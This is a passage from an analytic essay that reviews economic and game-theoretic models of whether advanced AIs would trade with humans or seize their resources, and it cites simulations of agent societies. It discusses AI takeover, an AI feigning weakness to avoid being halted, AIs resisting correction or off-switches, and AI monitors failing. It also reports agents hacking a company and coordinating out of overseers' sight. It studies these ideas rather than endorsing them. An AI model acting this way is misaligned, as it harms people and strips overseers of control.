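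This peace is fragile. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving themselves less than 3,000. They would then prefer to leave it alone, and an AI that nobody controls does best by attacking. The AI also has reason to doubt people's promise, because they give something up every year they keep it.

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from each one. For example, people might supply computing power for the AI to use as it likes in return for a cure for some cancer. Salib and Goldstein have in mind billions of ordinary deals that courts can enforce, not a grand contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, since nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. The AI would also need property rights, to keep what it earns, and the right to sue those who harm it.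 Either side would then lose future trade if it attacked.

Suppose trade is worth 300 a year to each side and both have a discount factor of 0.9. All future trade is then worth 3,000 today, which raises each side's payoff from peace to 6,000. Attacking a peaceful opponent still brings only 5,000, so each side now does best to keep the peace if the other does. But if the other attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 and doing nothing brings 0, so attacking is still the best response. Mutual attack therefore remains an equilibrium, and trade keeps the peace only if each side expects the other to be peaceful.

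The trade also has to be worth more than 200 a year to each side, or a surprise attack is the better option. It could fall below that as AIs improve and need people less. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage will give people something to sell for longer than many expect. Even if AIs are better at everything, their time may be too valuable to spend on simple tasks, so they would pay people to do them.

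### How a war with AIs might start

In a separate work, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein is more pessimistic. He uses Fearon's bargaining model and identifies three causes of war that he thinks are especially likely to arise between people and AIs.

The first is disagreement about who would win. Nobody can predict how an AI would do in a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. There are no past wars between humans and AIs to learn from, and biological weapons may not harm a computer. This uncertainty need not make the two sides disagree about the odds, but Goldstein expects AIs and people to interpret the same evidence differently. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but an obedient servant, and so feel certain of victory. By Fearon's formula, the two sides could then settle only if the AI put its own chance of winning below their combined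 losses from a war.

The second cause is a shift in power. AIs improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they may increasingly improve themselves. Any bargain struck today would therefore soon be out of date. The two sides may also quarrel over sources of power, such as an off-switch or an AI's right to improve itself. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, much as the Finns feared they would if they gave Stalin the islands.

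Goldstein's third cause is a shortage of focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to respect. Armies have stopped at rivers, or refrained from using gas. Such limits tend to hold when both sides have something similar to protect. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. But a side that holds back against an all-out attacker gets nothing, so both may choose total war out of caution. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect.

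This third cause better explains how a war might get worse than why it would begin. The prospect of total war may even make war less likely to start, as the fear of nuclear war may have done.

Neither work covers AIs vastly stronger than people. Goldstein writes that strategic models do not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing. Salib and Goldstein focus on AIs within a wide margin of human ability. They write that the strongest systems may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Barnett, however, meant his claim to hold even for very powerful agents.

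### Four restraints on a stronger AI

Thompson, an economist, does consider an AI that no government can control. His AI cares nothing for people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, for which it needs zinc that people own. He begins with a weaker AI that people can still punish, and then takes away their advantages one at a time:

| Situation | What restrains the AI | What the AI does | Must it want people to keep producing? |
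|---|---|---|---|
| A government can punish theft | The punishment | Buys the zinc | No |
| Several AIs each rule an area | People can move to a rival | Takes a little each year | Yes |
| One AI rules everyone | It wants zinc next year too | Taxes people | Yes |
| The AI has a single chance to take zinc | People have not made the zinc yet | Pays in advance | Yes |

The government will punish theft only if punishing it is less harmful than tolerating it. Otherwise the AI can steal safely. In the second and third cases, the AI also has to be patient, for the same reason as Olson's bandit. Thompson thinks it will be, because a program with backup copies can expect to exist for a very long time. He therefore warns against making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure.

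In the last case, the AI chooses between buying zinc and ignoring people to pursue its next-best project. If the zinc is worth 100 to it and the project is worth 60, it will pay in advance if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.6. If the project is worth 90, the factor must be at least 0.9, and if the project is worth 100, the AI will ignore people. Thompson describes this case as the worst for people, but under his payoffs, a patient AI that pays in advance leaves them as well off as ordinary trade does and better off than a tax does.

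Thompson again argues from comparative advantage that a superintelligence would want zinc from people because the AI has better uses for its computing power, such as planning interstellar travel.

The argument from comparative advantage leaves out what people consume. Suppose a group of people needs 10 units of energy to live and produce a tonne of zinc, and the AI could produce the same tonne with 4 units. If the energy belongs to the people and the AI cannot take it, the AI gains by buying their zinc for anything worth less than 4 units. But if the AI can take the energy, it can make the zinc itself and have 6 units left over. Comparative advantage therefore explains why trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them, but does not show that trading is better than replacing them.

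People can refuse to mine zinc for an AI, but they cannot withhold land or sunlight from it, just as Leeson's villagers could not withhold their forests.

Thompson also argues that an AI that enslaved people would feed, educate and care for them as far as this made them more productive. This is a weak safeguard because it protects only people who produce more than they cost to keep. King Leopold's agents in the Congo also wanted people to keep producing, but they killed many of them.

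Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but it might harm them by accident, for instance by polluting. People could then pay it to stop, and the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing they have.

### When an AI can do without people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a preprint (Mohseni, 2026), models the choice between trade and seizure when AIs are more capable than humans. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners, so Mohseni compares people's situation with their life before AI, the no-interaction baseline, rather than with what they would have after a war.

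In the model, people and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. A share x is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to people, where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63. If AI then raises s to 10, people get the same payoff from a tenth of the resources, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

The AI cares nothing for people and wants to produce as much as possible. Without human help, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of what it would otherwise be. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at θ = 1 it does not need people at all. Counting its highest possible output as 1, it reasons as follows:

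1. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces θ.
2. If it leaves people a share x, enough to keep them working, it produces 1 − x.
3. It therefore prefers the second option only if x is less than 1 − θ.
4. People are better off than before AI only if x is more than 0.1.
5. Both conditions can hold only if 1 − θ is more than 0.1.

Assuming people can keep working on a tenth of the resources or less, exchange can benefit both sides only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without people. Making the AI a hundred times as capable doesn't change this by itself, because its output would be a hundred times as large whether it traded or seized.

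| Output the AI would lose without people | Largest share it would leave them | Worth to people (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

These shares are upper limits, and an AI that bargains well will leave people less. Suppose people need only 5 per cent of the resources to keep working, and would lose half of their pre-AI payoff if bargaining failed, which puts their disagreement point at 0.32. An AI with almost all the bargaining power would offer them 5 per cent of the resources, worth 0.39. They would accept, since 0.39 is more than 0.32, but they would be much worse off than before AI. Like the farmer who gained by paying tribute, they would wish they had never met the other party. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

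Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of assumptions. In 62 per cent of them, some division of resources would have benefited both sides. People ended up better off than before, without the AI caring about them, in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities, but they show how much bargaining power can matter.

Even if several AIs bid for human help, people can get at most the whole value of that help. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement point, however much the AI needs the product. To avoid this, people would have to sell as a group, as the medieval guilds did. A small group that controlled the supply of chips might do well while most people did badly.

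People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. If productivity rises tenfold, they can remain better off than before as long as the output the AI would lose without their help, plus the output they could destroy, comes to more than a tenth of its total. An AI that would lose 4 per cent by going without people might share with them if they could destroy another 7 per cent. But this leverage also gives the AI a reason to want people gone, and it shrinks if the AI grows faster than people's ability to harm it. Sabotage that destroys 1,000 units takes a fifth of the output of an AI that makes 5,000, but only a thousandth of the output of one that makes a million.

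Once people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on whether the AI cares about them. Mohseni represents this by a number α between 0 and 1, the weight that the AI gives to human welfare, with the rest going to its own goal. Suppose the AI no longer needs people, and all the resources together would let it produce κ units of whatever it wants. Leaving people a tenth costs the AI 0.1κ and gives them 0.63. It therefore has to give human welfare enough weight that

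α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × 0.1κ.

α must be more than 0.94 if κ is 100, and more than 0.999 if κ is 10,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI finds more to do with each unit of resources. Mohseni concludes that trade cannot replace alignment, the work of giving AIs goals that people share.

A useful partner can be replaced, as horses were. The number of horses and mules in the United States collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison has limits, because horses never owned land, signed contracts or controlled the supply of parts for the machines that replaced them.

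### Satiable goals and AIs that leave people alone

The result about near-perfect alignment depends on the AI having insatiable goals, so that it always wants more resources and values them more as its abilities grow. Mohseni acknowledges that this may be false. In simulated cases where the AI was independent and bargained well, and people had a lot to lose, the median weight it had to give human welfare was 0.98 if its use for resources grew with its abilities and 0.51 if that use stayed the same. If the AI already has all the resources it can use, even a slight regard for people is enough, just as the weak survive in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle when the strong have all they can consume.

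A second concession is that people lose nothing when bargaining fails with an AI that can get everything it wants without affecting what they have. Their disagreement point is then as high as their no-interaction baseline. People would be no worse off than before AI, though the two sides would not be partners. This is close to Barnett's point that an AI with no need for people also has less reason to harm them.

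An AI could still make people poorer without breaking any law, by outbidding them for land, energy and metals. Landowners could sell at a high price, but tenants would face higher rents. Barnett expected law to protect people's property, but this could leave people who own little unprotected.

Mohseni also agrees with Barnett that people who care only about consumption would take few resources to satisfy. But many people would also want to be able to correct the AI, and an AI with a goal of its own has reason to resist. In one version of the model, where people value control as much as consumption and the AI's goal is bounded, the more reliably correction works, the more weight the AI has to give human welfare before it will accept correction. That weight has to be at least one sixth if correction works one time in ten, and at least two thirds if it always works.

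### How much an AI would lose without people

Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than they seem to, because Thompson asks whether a powerful AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be better off than before AI. An AI that taxed people heavily for centuries would fit both accounts.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree about whether a far more capable AI would still gain more from human output than from the resources that people use up, and neither has measured it. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that it would. Mohseni expects the AI's need for people to fade, but says that this is an assumption and that new tasks for people might keep appearing.

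A more capable AI may still depend on people, so tests of what it can do would not settle whether it would trade with them or seize what they have. It would be more useful to know how far the AI's output would fall if people stopped making chips, running power stations, mining metals and repairing machines. Counting automated tasks could be misleading. If people do 1 per cent of the work in a chip factory, but the factory stops without them, they may control nearly all of its output. They could lose that leverage within months once someone automates the last step that needs them.

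How long it would take to replace people also matters. Suppose an AI could replace all human workers within five years but would produce nothing in the meantime. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, it would lose 41 per cent of the value of its future output. With a factor of 0.99, it would lose only 5 per cent, less than the tenth that people need in the example. So the patience that Thompson relies on protects people only if the AI expects to need them indefinitely. If it can replace them, a patient AI has less reason to keep them than an impatient one.

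If AI made people a hundred times as productive, they could match their old standard of living with 1 per cent of the resources. The AI would then have to lose only a little more than 1 per cent without people for trade to serve it better than seizure, so trade could keep benefiting people for much longer. But people will always need some land, food and energy, so the share of resources they need cannot shrink for ever.

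An AI may also have reason to hide the evidence. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weak, provided that it loses little by hiding its capability and the deception is hard to detect. This is true whether or not the AI cares about people, so catching it in the deception would not show that it is hostile. Records of who works in chip factories and power stations are probably harder to fake than a low test score.

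## Whether AIs would keep the law among themselves and leave humans out

AIs that need nothing from people may still need protection from each other. If they rely on property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law covers what people own, then robbing people would break rules that the AIs want to keep. This could protect people after they have lost all other leverage, but only if the AIs cannot exclude people from the law while keeping it among themselves.

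### Many AIs or one

Barnett regards the ability to coordinate as a matter of degree. He expects AIs to get better at it gradually, so people would see power concentrating and could pull back if the danger grew too great. He thinks that by the time AIs run the world, they will coordinate only modestly better than people do, and that any later problems would be for smarter descendants to handle.

Barnett also doubts that AIs will share the same aims. Rival companies train different models, and developers then adjust each model for different jobs. Even exact copies may have different aims, because each may want money or computing power for itself. Agents that agree on a goal still have to exchange information and divide the work efficiently, which large organisations find hard. In human affairs, one party rarely holds more than about 80 per cent of the wealth or power, and Barnett expects the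 same among AIs.

One commenter objected that engineers already merge models by combining their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Barnett replied that by merging he meant two agents becoming one that pursues a mixture of their goals, and he doubted that combining weights reliably does this. The commenter answered that the limits of present AIs are weak evidence about later ones. Another commenter doubted that early warning would help much, since people noticed climate change long ago and still struggle to limit it.

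However, people could lose everything to AIs that never merge. The AIs could compete and even fight each other while agreeing that any of them may take human property. Barnett's reasons for expecting many separate AIs do not rule out such an agreement.

### Law before values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values and more about whether they obey a law that both sides accept. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for low prices, pleasant company and protection from theft, not for surveys of its inhabitants' values. Likewise, people whose work is no longer worth much could live on income from their property if the robots respected their ownership of it. Hanson expected this to work if the robots used the same law with people as among themselves.

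A writer who had at first doubted Hanson later suggested two reasons why AIs might not leave humans out of the law. Anyone who wants a majority to rob a minority has to recruit supporters, and anyone they approach may report the plot. Supporters also have to consider that the next majority may leave them out. Neither reason depends on human nature, and the second also kept the weakest agent safe in the coalition models.

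The same writer warned that the safety of old people is poor evidence for Hanson's view, because most people would not want to rob them. Workers also have parents and expect to grow old themselves, but an AI will never become a human pensioner.

Guive Assadi likewise argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs that expropriated people would each have to fear being next. Even an AI that kept its own property would suffer, because others would stop working and investing, leaving little to buy. Assadi estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The other 49 states could change the law and take it, but they do not. Fear of the precedent may be part of the reason, though many Americans would also think that taking it was wrong. The Native peoples of Alaska had less protection in 1867, when the United States bought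 the territory from Russia without asking them.

In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), Assadi contrasts his proposal with Salib and Goldstein's, in which AIs still want to employ people, for instance to maintain data centres. His argument could still work after AIs stop needing human labour, because it relies on AIs fearing each other.

### Mice, hens and empires

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs could have law without including people in it. Human societies have property law, but animals have only the protections that people choose to give them. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen concludes that he will also steal from his neighbours. Similarly, other AIs might still trust an AI that took human property.

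The comparison with hens leaves out that people start as the owners of nearly everything. AIs would acquire much of their property from people, so a court that voided human titles might cast doubt on AIs' titles too. But that gives people little protection if the AIs can pass a law that confirms their own titles and cancels the rest. American settlers often held land that the government had bought from tribes, and this did not secure the land the tribes still had.

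*If Anyone Builds It* also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. Nobody would expect the human residents to put up with this for long. Unlike mice, people understand what they own and could hire AIs as lawyers and managers. But those AIs would have to be loyal, and people might not be able to tell whether they were.

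A forum comment on Hanson's argument compares AIs to the European powers, which fought each other constantly but divided up much of the world with little fighting over the division. In 1884–85, fourteen governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming the African coast, and no African ruler took part. A Native American nation that expected the Europeans' rules to protect it because it had signed treaties would have been badly mistaken. Barnett could reply that AIs, unlike the Europeans, would start out inside the legal system of the people they might rob. This is a real difference, but the Cherokee had access to American courts and were still removed from their land.

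### What would tie human property to AI property

The strength of the fear of being next can be written as a simple condition. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and the AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize everything and divide it in proportion to what they already have, a fraction c of all wealth goes to waste, and each AI then runs a risk r of losing all it has in a later seizure. Each AI gains on average only if

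(1 − c)(1 − r) > 1 − h.

If nothing is wasted, the AIs gain by robbing people only if r is less than h. People who own a tenth of all wealth are therefore safe if robbing them would expose each AI to a risk of more than 10 per cent. If they own only a hundredth, a risk of more than 1 per cent is enough. With waste of 5 per cent, people who own a tenth are safe if the risk is a little above 5 per cent. But if r and c are both close to zero, the AIs gain by taking even the last hundredth.

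The risk is close to zero if every AI regards people as a special case. The writer who came to agree with Hanson therefore thought that people would be safer without an obvious line between them and machines, for example if there were many kinds of robots and many mixtures of robot and human. Separate laws or courts for the two groups would be dangerous because they would mark a clear boundary where a seizure could stop. Assadi's proposal fits this advice fairly well, since it would let AIs earn wages, make contracts and own any kind of property that a person can. If people and AIs owned shares in the same companies and lent each other money, taking people's assets would also be more wasteful.

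The risk to the AIs themselves would also depend on how they defined their victims. A rule that the less capable lose their property would threaten every AI that expects newer models to overtake it, but a rule that only living creatures lose theirs would not threaten any AI.

AIs may also be able to remove the fear by making promises that other AIs can check. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, they might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to trust, or jointly build another AI to represent them all. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. If AIs could prove to each other that they would rob only people, they would have no reason to fear the precedent.

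### When AIs police each other

Even if AIs start out with a rule against robbing people, they may stop enforcing it without anyone planning this. Mohseni models a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave people a share x of their resources. Misaligned variants leave people nothing, but monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take a fraction σ of its resources. Of each unit, an aligned variant keeps 1 − x and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average, so misaligned variants spread if the expected penalty, σq, is less than x.

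The monitors may themselves be AIs from the same population. In that case, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, because only aligned ones report offenders. If misaligned variants make up a share z, the expected penalty falls to σq(1 − z), and policing fails once z is above

1 − x / (σq).

Suppose aligned variants leave people a tenth of the resources. At first the monitors catch 80 per cent of offenders and take half of what they have, so the expected penalty is 0.4. Policing then fails once misaligned variants make up more than 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 75 per cent of the population:

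| Misaligned share of AIs | Expected penalty | A misaligned variant keeps | An aligned variant keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The limit of 75 per cent falls to 50 per cent if the monitors catch only 40 per cent of offenders, and to zero if they catch 20 per cent. It also falls to 50 per cent if aligned variants leave people a fifth of the resources instead of a tenth, because giving up more puts those variants at a greater disadvantage. If most AIs were copies of one model, a single fault in training could put the whole population past the limit at once, without misaligned variants having to spread slowly from a few.

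The penalty in this model is for leaving people nothing. AIs could punish theft from each other severely and still have no penalty for theft from people, so strict law among AIs does not by itself restrain misaligned variants.

AIs that all care somewhat about people can also fail to support them. If one AI gives people resources, every other AI that cares about people gets what it wanted without giving anything up, so each would rather leave the giving to others. The AIs that give most then grow most slowly. Mohseni finds that one well-aligned AI is therefore not enough. In a simulated transition to AIs that no longer need people, people fell below their pre-AI standard of living three quarters of the way through if the mix of AI variants stayed the same, and less than a third of the way through if the more successful variants spread quickly.

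These results depend on the assumption that AIs grow by keeping resources. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, they can favour the generous ones. Mohseni counts retiring a misaligned model as a penalty and recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

In reply to Hanson, Mohseni points out that somebody has to enforce the law after people have lost their leverage. If an AI enforces it, it matters whether that AI cares about people. If the law is a constraint built into every AI, that constraint is a form of alignment. Hanson may be right that respect for property is easier to instil than a full set of human values, but developers would still have to instil it.

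### Agents that trade, steal and vote

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It investigated a real case in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking the company Hugging Face and coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved.

Experiments with simulated societies give more direct evidence about law and property. In an early one, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), language-model agents fought at first, then submitted to a sovereign and traded peacefully, much as Hobbes described. But the researchers had designed the agents' characters around a theory of human evolution, and the model had very likely learned about Hobbes from its training data.

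*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. The towns differed only in which language models ran the agents. Every town had the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents could break them. Agents could also give each other credits and propose laws, which needed 70 per cent of the votes to pass. Agents that ran out of energy died.

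| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | Thefts, assaults and arson | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | none | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | rose steadily to the end | moderate |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | little before the town collapsed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | few | none |
| All four models mixed | 3 | more than 350 | the most, but close to deadlock |

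The count of 183 crimes comes from Fortune (2026), which also reports that the Grok agents died out within four days. The figure for the mixed town comes from heise's *Research simulation*.

The same written rules led to very different results, so a shared legal code was not enough to keep order. Copies of one model did not reliably act as a group either. The Claude agents agreed on nearly everything, while the Grok agents attacked each other. Barnett expects a future in which different kinds of agents live under one law. The mixed town comes closest to that, and seven of its ten agents died. However, Akkil and colleagues report figures from only one run of each town, though they say repeated runs turned out broadly alike. Three of the four models were also small, fast versions, and the failure of the GPT-5-mini town is probably better evidence about competence than about law.

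Another experiment let agents vote to expel one of their own. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round. The agents wrote laws as short computer programs, and a law took effect if a majority approved it. A law could limit catches, move money between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, with 40 runs for each set of conditions.

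When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 per cent of runs with lawmaking and 52.5 per cent without it. Given the number of comparisons, this difference could be chance. When the lake could feed only four agents, the figures were 2.5 per cent and zero. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but in the main runs a law whose preview named the victim passed only 1.6 per cent of the time.

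This is only limited good news for the weak, because the agents were much more willing to expel a member whom the preview did not name. Rehm showed voters one expulsion law in different forms. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in some future crisis. Giving voters the full program did not close the gap. Louisiana's voting rules likewise shut out Black citizens without mentioning race.

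Self-interest mattered as well. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion laws 85 per cent of the time when they named another agent and 3 per cent of the time when they named Qwen itself. When the group started with 100 units in a common treasury, agents proposed almost no expulsions and shared the money instead, and all five survived to the end in ten of the 40 runs.

Neither Rehm's fishery nor the simulated towns had a weaker group with property that the others could seize. The agents began as equals, so any of them might have been the next victim, a risk that AIs robbing people might not face. Groups of five or ten, observed for 12 rounds or 15 days, are also very weak evidence of whether a coalition would last. A more relevant experiment would give some agents property but no means of defending it, let the stronger ones vote on taking it, and run long enough to show whether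 the winners then robbed each other.
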